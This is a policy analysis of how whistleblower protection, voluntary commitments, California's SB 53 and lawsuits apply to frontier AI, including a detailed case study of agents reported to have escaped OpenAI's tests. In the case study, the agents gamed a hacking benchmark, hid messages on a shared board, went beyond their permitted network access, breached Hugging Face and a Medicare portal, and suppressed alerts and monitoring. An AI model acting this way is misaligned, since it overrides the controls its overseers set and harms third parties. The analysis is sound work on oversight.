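Suppose an engineer holds $2 million in equity and believes she has a 60% chance of losing all of it if she reports her company. Her expected loss from reporting is $1.2 million. If California paid her 10% to 30% of a $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation of SB 53, she would receive $100,000 to $300,000. Even if the fine were certain, her expected net loss would be at least $900,000.

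The 60% figure is close to the overall retaliation rate in Beri and Baker's sample, but many of those whistleblowers kept their jobs. At a 25% risk, which is nearer the rate of unjust dismissal, she would still expect to lose $500,000, more than the largest reward. An engineer at OpenAI would mainly risk unvested shares, because the company has promised not to cancel vested equity.

The table shows how several reforms would change her expected gain or loss. Each row starts from the 60% risk and includes only the changes it names. The last column accounts for the chance that her report never leads to a fine.

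| Reform | If a fine is certain | If a fine has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 million | −$1.2 million |
| Reward of 10–30% of a $1 million fine | −$1.1 million to −$900,000 | −$1.18 million to −$1.14 million |
| Reward of 10–30% of a $10 million fine | −$200,000 to +$1.8 million | −$1 million to −$600,000 |
| Reward of 10–30% of a $100 million fine | +$8.8 million to +$28.8 million | +$800,000 to +$4.8 million |
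| A 50% chance of recovering lost equity | −$600,000 | −$600,000 |
| A 50% chance of recovering double the lost equity | $0 | $0 |
| Anonymity that cuts the risk to 10% | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |
| Anonymity, a 50% chance of recovering lost equity, and a reward from a $1 million fine | $0 to +$200,000 | −$80,000 to −$40,000 |

Paying whistleblowers the same percentages of fines as the SEC does would achieve little in California, because SB 53's fines are so small. The SEC pays rewards only in cases with penalties above $1 million, so a single maximum fine under SB 53 would not qualify. The chance to receive a share of a $100 million fine would change an employee's decision about whether to report, even if such a fine were unlikely. European law allows larger fines for the biggest developers, but the EU does not pay rewards.

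Legal protection can help the engineer more than a small reward if it covers her equity and she has a realistic chance of winning. At the 6.5% success rate Moberly found on appeal, she would still expect to lose about $1.12 million. Doubling her back pay might not help much either, because courts usually subtract what a worker earns in a new job, and a skilled engineer may find one quickly. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let her recover lost equity under existing law, but they want statutes to make this explicit. They also want fines for retaliation to rise with a company's revenue; California's fine is $10,000, which is half a percent of the value of her shares.

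Anonymity protects whistleblowers in a different way, by keeping the company from knowing whom to punish. It may be hard to achieve in a small AI team. Four whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

The table leaves out immigration consequences. An engineer on a work visa who loses her job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country, but her retaliation case could last for years. Ganz and Koch recommend letting such workers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe their claim.

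Reporting doesn't have to be profitable for employees to do it, though. An engineer who would give up $300,000 to prevent a disaster will probably stay silent if she expects to lose $1.2 million, but she may speak if anonymity reduces the expected loss to $200,000. Well-designed protection could enable people like her to report when they already want to but can't afford it. They also need to believe that officials will act, because few people would risk even $200,000 on a warning they expect to be ignored.

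## How each tool worked in OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face. Months earlier, OpenAI executives had reportedly set aside a warning from two employees. The breach and its aftermath tested all four tools.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
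| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and some forbidden internet access |
| June | OpenAI's agents breach an Australian Medicare portal |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing whose agents did it |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigates an alert and traces the breach to its own agents |
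| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role |
| August 21 | OpenAI asks California to widen SB 53 |
| September | Australia's government learns of the Medicare breach |
| September 29 | The *New York Times* reports the employees' warning, and six companies sign the White House Accord |
| End of September | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| October 1 | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers |
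| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

### The warning to executives

The two employees warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. The *New York Times* saw the messages, and Business Standard carried the *Times* story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

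OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but that it needed to improve faster. 杨 (2026) reports his reply in Chinese in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

The warning about poor monitoring concerned the weakness that later let the agents operate for weeks before anyone stopped them. It was less specific than a warning that agents would attack another company, and executives at a large developer probably hear many general worries. The public doesn't know how many of the others proved unfounded.

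The *Times* story mentions no retaliation against either employee, and both had already spoken up to people with the power to act, so stronger protection might not have changed anything at this stage. They could also have gone to California's attorney general. But unless the poor monitoring seemed to break OpenAI's published safety framework, SB 53 would have required them to show a catastrophic danger, which is difficult when the complaint is that monitoring is too weak to detect one. They later spoke to a newspaper, which SB 53 does not explicitly protect.

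### Signs that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first sign to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In many of these runs, the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Over the following weeks they got around both limits, and they used a shared piece of software as a message board to pass on what they had found.

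One OpenAI team saw the agents' messages and internet access in late May. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that responders traced the June 27 alert to the message board, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the shared software. OpenAI's repair happened to erase the message board, and the company then restarted the tests. The people leading the repair did not understand that agents had been communicating, although colleagues had seen them do it weeks before. By July 8 the agents had a new message board.

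OpenAI's staff and tools had already recorded the danger, so the company did not need a whistleblower to discover it. But the information did not reach the right people, and OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to see what its models could do at their most capable. The company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. Some agents looked for the answers on other companies' systems, and one wrote in its reasoning that what they were doing was "arguably unauthorized."

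OpenAI later reviewed its records with its monitoring tools and found that this kind of cheating had become more common during training, which had sometimes rewarded it. This supports the two employees, since closer monitoring might have revealed the trend before July. But OpenAI had improved the tools using what it learned from the incident, so the versions available in May might have caught less.

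### Which company disclosed the breach first

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says that OpenAI itself revealed the incident. Koch and his two co-authors, who criticise OpenAI and support whistleblowers, write that OpenAI disclosed it only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, announced that autonomous agents had broken into part of its systems, but the company did not know which model had powered them. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) acknowledged Hugging Face's earlier disclosure and was the first to identify the cause, which was its own models.

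It is less certain how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says that one of its security alerts led to an investigation on July 19, and that staff connected the incident to Hugging Face the next day. The California Department of Justice alleges in its complaint that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Hugging Face could not have named OpenAI as the attacker on July 16, but the two companies may have been in contact after that. On either account, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, while OpenAI, which was running the agents, took more than a week.

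Hugging Face had not identified the attacker, so OpenAI could have kept quiet for longer. OpenAI went public a day after connecting its agents to the attack, which counts in favour of voluntary disclosure. But Hugging Face's investigators might eventually have traced the agents to OpenAI, so the company also had a reason to disclose the incident first.

Voluntary safeguards made it harder for the victim, Hugging Face, to analyse the attack. Its staff tried to use leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code. The staff had to switch to a model they could run on their own computers. OpenAI later gave them access to a programme for trusted security researchers.

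### The Medicare portal and later disclosures

In June, before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government said OpenAI did not notify it until 84 days later, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*. *Information Age* reported in November that Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

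The 84 days include any time before OpenAI knew about the breach. The company was still reviewing logs of agent activity going back to January, so it may have found the breach late. If it did, a reporting deadline would have made little difference, because such deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident. A duty to monitor the agents would have helped more. If OpenAI found the breach soon after it happened, a deadline could have spared Australia weeks of delay. Sam Altman said of the late disclosures, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

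Koch and his co-authors list further attacks involving a German-language wiki and websites of US government agencies. They also write that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, most of them from May or June.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the company in an interview that *Media Monitor* summarises. He attributed the known escapes to one cluster of tests in May and June, which involved a few models and flawed procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. The dates of most published cases fit this explanation. But on the day of the interview, OpenAI published a report on another escape to the internet, the first since it had taken preventive measures. It had also paused training of its latest models. In October, OpenAI disclosed that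 agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

Chen said that OpenAI now monitored every training run and had moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources from training to improving safety. No law required either change. The company could make both within weeks, as supporters of voluntary commitments would expect, but it had reportedly declined to improve monitoring when doing so risked delaying a release.

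### Why SB 53 required no report

*Politico* reported that the Hugging Face breach fell outside California's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web. The main reason is that loss of control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and this breach injured nobody.

Another part of the definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The breach fits that description well, but the harm it caused appears to have fallen far below the law's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage.

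The remaining exception covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. A lawyer could argue that it covers these agents because they evaded OpenAI's controls for weeks, in tests of hacking rather than deception, and OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world. OpenAI could reply that getting around a control is different from deceiving the people who set it, and that agents looking for test answers did not reveal a catastrophic risk. No court has ruled on the question.

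Other American laws left the same gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. That rule did not apply to OpenAI because its shares are not listed. Every state requires companies to report breaches that expose certain personal information, but a company whose model only behaves alarmingly in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

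The state therefore learned about the breach from public announcements. A reporting duty would have mattered most if Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, because OpenAI could then have fixed the problem and stayed silent without breaking the incident rule.

### OpenAI's request to widen the law

On August 3 Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose when their agents hack someone. Eighteen days later OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents. According to The Next Web, OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as model behaviour that might defeat a third party's security and expose that party's private data.

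If California's reporting rule used this definition, it would clearly cover the breach of Hugging Face and probably the one in Australia, whether or not anyone was hurt. Sabin reports that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level control of part of its cloud infrastructure. That was a serious loss of control over systems that are supposed to contain the models, but the definition would not cover it because no third party's security was involved. The messages that agents exchanged in May might not count either, although they were the earliest chance to prevent what followed. OpenAI separately proposed stronger cybersecurity throughout development, which might reduce internal breaches but would not necessarily make companies report them.

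Nathan Calvin of Encode, the group that sponsored SB 53, mocked OpenAI's claim to have supported the law but welcomed the request. He wrote that many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release, and that it helps when OpenAI tells them so. According to The Next Web, *Business Insider* offered a less generous reading, that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its unreleased models were while taking credit for slowing them down. The proposal could be both self-serving and an improvement. It was unlikely to succeed quickly because California's legislature was in the last days of its session.

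### Three dismissals after the Accord

On September 12 Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. On September 29 OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord, which calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Two days later the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dismissals became public the following week.

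The researchers explained their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak had been a contact for METR, one of two nonprofits that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni was working with several AI companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning understandable, so that people can monitor it. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

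Wang, however, says that she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It gave no further details.

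An employee can do valuable safety work and still share information a company has good reason to protect, such as details of an unfixed security flaw. OpenAI may also have been unable to defend itself fully without revealing more. But the researchers deny going beyond their jobs, and outsiders can't judge without seeing the policies and the messages. The timing proves little, because two days is short for an investigation and OpenAI probably began it before the Accord.

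The three dismissed employees fear that the way OpenAI has talked about their dismissals will discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly. Whoever is right, employees whose job includes helping an evaluator now know that doing so can end in dismissal, but they cannot tell from OpenAI's statement what is allowed. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing a clear rule on what staff may share with evaluators.

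### Talking to an outside evaluator

No American whistleblower law clearly protects an employee who gives information to an evaluator like METR. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. California's general whistleblower law has a similar list, which includes public bodies conducting an investigation. METR is on neither list because it is a private nonprofit, even when the developer has invited it in. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy covers internal reports and reports to government bodies.

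Senator Grassley's bill might not protect disclosures to an evaluator. Bullock and Arnold think it would probably not protect disclosures to watchdog groups, and the same could easily be true for evaluators. European law lets a company appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel. An evaluator appointed to do this could receive protected reports through that channel, but an ordinary evaluation contract would not be enough.

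A dismissed researcher such as Korbak or Balesni might have a better claim if he had also told a manager about a breach of law. California law would protect that report and put much of the burden of proof on OpenAI. But neither man's published account depends on such a report. Wang would find it even harder to use any whistleblower law, because opening an email by mistake is not reporting a danger.

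Legislators could extend whistleblower protection to employees who report to evaluators, at least evaluators that a company has hired or that a law requires. They would need to limit the protection to reports made to organisations that can keep secrets, for the same reason that LawAI wants reports to go to secure government offices. Illinois has reason to settle this soon, because its mandatory audits begin in 2028 and auditors will depend on what employees tell them.

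### California's investigation and lawsuit

State governments reacted faster than they usually do to a new kind of harm. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of states that accused OpenAI of failing to test its technology responsibly. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena in August, and other states asked OpenAI to preserve its documents.

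California had more leverage than most because its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had helped clear OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 and signed a binding agreement in which the company made security commitments. These include an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by *Politico*. Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of that month.

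Bonta sued on November 16, just under four months after OpenAI admitted its role. It appears to be the first state lawsuit over the breach, according to the BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and makes two claims:

- **Public nuisance.** OpenAI's way of developing and testing models allegedly endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.
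- **Unfair competition.** OpenAI allegedly misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring that it did not provide. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

Unlike SB 53's loss-of-control rule, both claims let the state act even if no one has died or been injured. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the practices the state considers risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 per violation, so the total will depend on how the court counts violations. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could affect the company much more than the penalties would.

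According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, about four times the number of cases it had published by mid-October. Many of these cases may have been trivial, and the two counts may use different definitions. But the public learned the larger number only because a government demanded answers and then sued.

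In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with some publicly available information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and resisted giving more. OpenAI disputes this. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made a transparent effort to understand the incidents, published technical and independent reports, and cooperated constructively with the attorney general. He added that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

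The state still has to prove its case. OpenAI can argue that it strengthened its safeguards once it understood the problem, while the state will point to the signs from May and June. The two employees' emails could become important evidence because the attorney general accuses OpenAI of *knowingly* testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and a written warning to executives would help show what they knew.

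### Washington's response

Merken and Scarcella write that the Federal Trade Commission could pursue OpenAI for deceptive claims about its safeguards. They write that the Justice Department could use existing hacking or fraud laws and argue that a company recklessly allowed its AI system to break them. They mention no open investigation by either agency into the Hugging Face breach in their article, published in mid-September, and neither agency appears to have announced one since. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, which may have led to inquiries that are not public.

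Members of Congress asked OpenAI about other incidents, and one member complained that the company was "refusing to tell" them. Lawmakers have also proposed a duty to report attempts by AI systems to evade human oversight, and a duty of care that the Commerce Department could enforce. The White House chose the Accord instead. Basu notes that the report of the ignored warning came out on the day of the signing, midway through Altman's speech at a developer conference. The administration therefore announced that companies would police themselves on the same day that evidence emerged that one of them had failed to do so.

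### What one company's case cannot show

OpenAI may look worse than its rivals partly because more people have examined it. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during testing. OpenAI has reported the most cases, which could mean its practices were worse, it ran more tests or it searched its records more thoroughly.

The case also leaves out any warnings that worked. If executives at another developer delayed a test because an employee objected, there was no breach and probably no news story. SB 53's reporting rule apparently did not apply, so the case shows a gap in one law but is weak evidence of how companies behave when they must report.

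Finally, these agents were looking for answers to a test. They caused real damage, but Hugging Face could close the security holes and rebuild its machines. Four months is a fairly quick response to a breach like that, but it would be far too slow if a model had helped someone release a pathogen.

| Tool | What it revealed | What it prevented or changed | Whom it punished | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
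| Whistleblower protection | The employees' warning, although the law played no visible part | Nothing known before the breach | Nobody | Executives knew months before the breach; the public learned 11 weeks after it |
| Voluntary commitments | OpenAI's role, a technical report, an independent investigation and 19 cases by mid-October | No breach prevented; later pauses and monitoring of all training runs | Nobody | 10 days from the break-in to OpenAI's announcement; 84 days to tell Australia |
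| Binding duties | Nothing through SB 53's incident reports | No breach prevented; OpenAI proposed a wider law | Nobody | No reporting deadline appears to have applied |
| Enforcement after harm | More than 80 losses of control during testing | No order yet | Nobody yet | About four months from the breach to California's lawsuit |

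## How the tools strengthen or weaken one another

California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's promises and may also draw on its employees' warnings, so here the tools strengthen one another. They can also weaken one another, for instance when engineers who fear a lawsuit stop writing down their doubts. So a government that already has one tool has to ask whether adding another will help.

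### Whether lawsuits make rules unnecessary

Governments often use both safety rules and lawsuits. An American drug company, for example, must test a drug before selling it and can still be sued if the drug injures someone. Economists long treated rules and lawsuits as substitutes and recommended whichever cost less to run. Licensing everyone who cuts down a tree would cost more than letting people sue careless neighbours, but for air pollution, regulation is cheaper than having everyone who breathes it sue.

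Shavell concluded that combining binding rules with liability for harm is generally better than using either alone, because some companies escape lawsuits or cannot pay. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) found another reason to combine them, which is that companies often cannot predict how much care a court will demand. This reason applies even if every victim sues and every company can pay.

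Under a negligence rule, a company pays damages only if it took less care than the court considers reasonable. A company that is slightly unsure of the standard tends to take too much care, because a little extra spending greatly reduces its chance of losing. If it is very unsure, extra spending barely changes its chances, so it takes too little. In a 1987 working paper, Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology with very uncertain standards, and frontier AI is a good example today.

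A legal minimum can help because a court is unlikely to accept less. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million to $50 million on testing a model, and that half of judges would accept $10 million as reasonable while half would insist on $50 million. A developer that spends less than its judge requires must pay for all the harm.

| Spending on testing | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost with lawsuits alone | Developer's expected cost with a $20 million minimum |
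|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $50 million | $60 million | $35 million | Not allowed |
| $20 million | $31 million | $51 million | $35.5 million | $51 million |
| $30 million | $18 million | $48 million | $39 million | $48 million |
| $40 million | $12 million | $52 million | $46 million | $52 million |
| $50 million | $8 million | $58 million | $50 million | $50 million |

Society does best if the developer spends $30 million. With lawsuits alone, the developer spends only $10 million, because spending $20 million to $40 million would leave it with the same 50% chance of losing. The last column uses Kolstad and colleagues' assumption that a legal minimum eliminates the lenient standard and leaves only the strict one. The developer then expects to pay for any harm, so it spends $30 million, even though the law requires only $20 million. In their model, the best legal minimum is usually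 lower than the best level of care, because the threat of a lawsuit leads to more care than the minimum requires.

The result depends on how judges react, as Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge. If the lenient judges accepted $20 million instead, the developer would spend only the minimum. Kolstad and colleagues also assume that the regulator always enforces the rule, which California cannot yet do, and they warn that a rule makes matters worse if companies are already too cautious. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 1998), a comment on the article, called the result a conjecture and completed the argument.

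Money cannot fully compensate someone for death or serious injury. D'Antoni and Tabbach show in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* that this can be another reason to combine rules with lawsuits.

### Whether obeying a rule should protect a company

Some economists think a company that satisfies a regulator should face smaller claims, or none. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, assume that a new product can benefit the public more than its maker, and that courts sometimes blame companies that did nothing wrong. Those mistakes can keep useful products off the market.

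Suppose a start-up builds a medical research model worth $200 million to society, of which the start-up would earn $20 million. The model has a 4% chance of causing a $3 billion accident, and no precaution would reduce that chance. The expected harm is $120 million, so society still gains from the release. But if courts would wrongly find the start-up negligent in a quarter of such accidents, it would expect to pay $30 million in damages. That is more than it would earn, so it would not release the model. A regulator could change that decision by certifying in advance that the model needs no further precautions and protecting the start-up from negligence claims.

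Regulators also make mistakes, and sometimes certify products that needed more precautions. Schwartzstein and Shleifer recommend full protection from liability only if even those products would do more good than harm. Otherwise, they would reduce the damages but keep some liability. They suggest that full protection might suit vaccines and other drugs, but not aircraft. Frontier models look more like aircraft, since wrongly certifying one could be disastrous.

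This argument also requires a regulator that judges each product. California does not certify models as safe, so compliance with SB 53 is a weak reason to excuse a developer from liability. Even when regulators do approve a product, American courts sometimes allow lawsuits over it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device blocks many lawsuits over its safety, but in 2009 it let a patient sue over a drug whose warning label the government had approved.

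The main difference between the two models is that Kolstad and colleagues worry that companies will take too little care, while Schwartzstein and Shleifer worry that companies will abandon useful products. Both could happen in AI, perhaps with large developers taking too little care and small ones abandoning useful products.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argue that regulators should start with persuasion and get tougher only if a company resists. They draw this as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. In their example, the regulator moves from persuasion to a warning letter, then to civil fines, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally permanent loss of the company's licence. A company that starts to cooperate gets gentler treatment again.

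The approach suits companies with mixed motives. Braithwaite interviewed executives and watched inspections in several industries, including nursing homes and coal mines. Some managers made expensive improvements even where inspectors never took anyone to court, while others exploited any leniency. Constant punishment would make conscientious managers resentful, but persuasion alone would let the others cheat.

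A regulator also needs moderate penalties. If it can only punish a television station by taking it off the air, it will almost never do so, and the station's owners know that. In the United States, enforcement powers over AI are split between state and federal governments. California's fines are trivial for the largest companies, while the Commerce Department is unlikely to pull a model off the market over a missing report. The European Union comes closest to having a full range of enforcement powers, since its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, impose large fines and restrict or withdraw the model.

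The evidence for the pyramid is limited. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group of agencies that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, including a tribunal known for "regulation by raised eyebrows". The study could not measure whether these agencies got better results. Gradual escalation also assumes that a regulator can safely be lenient about a first violation. That is reasonable for late paperwork, but not for a violation that could lead to a pandemic.

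Ayres and Braithwaite also describe "enforced self-regulation", which resembles SB 53. Under both, each company writes its own rules, and breaking them is illegal. But in Ayres and Braithwaite's version, a regulator must approve the rules first and can send weak ones back, and outside groups can comment. Each company also has an internal compliance team, whose director must tell the regulator whenever managers overrule the team's recommendations, and failing to do so is a crime.

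SB 53 has no such approval step and no duty to report overruled warnings. If OpenAI's compliance team had objected to the poor monitoring and executives had overruled it, such a duty would have alerted the state before the Hugging Face breach. It might also have encouraged executives to pressure the team not to object. Braithwaite warns in *Responsive regulation* that companies' money will corrupt regulation unless third parties are involved. The Midas Project already acts as an informal third party in California, but it can check only what companies publish.

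### How the tools help one another

Once a law makes a company's promise binding, an employee who sees the company break it can report a violation without having to show that a catastrophe might follow.

In Facebook's privacy case, several tools worked in sequence. By 2018, the Federal Trade Commission had already put the company under a binding order over its privacy promises. That year, Christopher Wylie revealed that his former employer, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* calls him one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a non-disclosure agreement, and says his account triggered several federal inquiries.

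The Commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek heavy penalties if the company violates an order, which explains the size of Facebook's later payment. An AI company that misled the public for the first time about its safety tests would probably face a much smaller federal penalty, if any.

Insiders can also help a regulator that is already on site. Braithwaite often saw coal mine safety directors take an inspector aside and explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair but would find the money if the inspector insisted. Nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia got a useful tip from staff on nearly every visit. Friendly inspectors learned more than hostile ones, although employees had more reason to talk if the agency sometimes punished people. An AI evaluator working inside a company might get similar tips, but nobody from California's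 government regularly visits AI developers.

Insiders' documents also matter in court. An email in which an executive dismisses a specific danger may be a victim's best proof of the malice or fraud that California requires for punitive damages. Records disclosed in a lawsuit can then help regulators and the public.

Published frameworks are useful evidence in an ordinary negligence case because they can help a court decide what reasonable care means. Lawyers can compare what a developer did with what it and its rivals promised. SB 53 itself sets no minimum level of safety, and only the attorney general can enforce its penalties, so Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* goes too far when it says the law creates a duty of care that courts can evaluate.

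A weak industry standard does not necessarily protect a company from liability. In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for the loss of two barges in a storm, because its tugs lacked working radios that could have received weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could reason the same way if every AI developer skipped the same cheap test.

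Fines can fund whistleblower rewards. Financial regulators pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty, and Beri and Baker recommend at least that share for AI whistleblowers, unless penalties are large enough to make a smaller share attractive.

### How they get in each other's way

Fear of lawsuits can discourage people from recording and sharing what they know. One American drug company told its staff to answer only what government inspectors asked and "not to volunteer anything," according to an executive Braithwaite interviewed. But the company's own compliance staff could ask anyone anything and expect an answer. An AI developer's lawyers might similarly advise engineers not to speculate about dangers in writing, or advise the company not to tell rivals about a near miss.

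American aviation law reduces this problem by separating safety investigations from lawsuits. Victims of a plane crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence in a claim for damages, but they can still obtain the company's original records and find their own experts. A similar rule for AI could keep a developer's confidential incident report out of court while leaving its emails and logs available. Protecting the original records too would take away evidence that victims need.

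Companies may also avoid sharing safety information with each other because they fear breaking competition law. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a government body or private regulator could act as an intermediary.

Security rules can conflict with outside evaluation. Very broad secrecy rules can make it risky for employees to explain a problem to an evaluator, as OpenAI's dismissed researchers say happened to them. A clear list of what staff may discuss would reduce the conflict, especially if the law protected employees who kept to it.

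Binding duties can make companies promise less, because a vague promise is harder to break. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 would allow a developer to write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Minimum standards would prevent this, but only if breaking them were expensive. A company that cared only about money would rather pay a $1 million fine than spend $5 million on a test. Ayres and Braithwaite explain that making a standard stricter without raising the penalty can reduce safety overall, because more companies decide to break it.

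Finally, a modest law may give politicians an excuse not to pass a stronger one, though legislators can also build on it, as Illinois did. Beri and Baker warn that companies could cite a generous whistleblower programme as a reason to resist audits, and suggest expanding such programmes gradually. Companies could cite a weak law in the same way.

### The chance that a warning works

These links and conflicts matter because a warning depends on several steps. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an insider notices a danger, a 30% chance that the insider then speaks up, and a 50% chance that the recipient can and does act in time. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12%.

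| Change | Notices | Speaks | Recipient acts | Chance that the warning works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Better monitoring means that someone always notices | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Employees become twice as willing to speak | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 24% |
| The recipient always acts | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 24% |
| Employees are twice as willing and the recipient always acts | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 48% |
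| Employees are twice as willing but the recipient has no power | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Employees are twice as willing, but poorer records halve the chance of noticing | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12% |

Doubling employees' willingness to speak is as valuable as doubling the chance that the recipient acts. But it achieves nothing if the recipient has no power, and none of these changes can help with a danger that nobody notices. The last row shows how a conflict between tools can cancel the benefit of a reform. If a new law made employees more willing to speak but also made colleagues stop recording problems, the public might be no safer.

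The numbers are invented, and in practice the steps affect one another. Employees may speak up more often when they expect a response, so strengthening whoever receives their reports could raise two of the numbers at once. One employee's silence matters less if several people have noticed the danger, though they may all stay quiet for the same reason.

An audit gives warnings another route that does not depend on an employee speaking up. In the original example, a report reaches the recipient 24% of the time. If an auditor independently finds and reports 40% of dangers, the chance that at least one warning arrives is 1 − (0.76 × 0.6), or about 54%. If the recipient still acts half the time, the chance of success rises from 12% to about 27%. That is slightly higher than it would be if employees' willingness to speak up doubled.

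### Four packages compared

SB 53 lets the attorney general act on a company's broken promises but provides few ways to discover them. The law also sets high thresholds for the dangers it covers. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that, for weapons, both California and New York count only models that give "expert-level assistance", which it calls a relatively high standard. A model that gave a beginner less help than that might still be dangerous.

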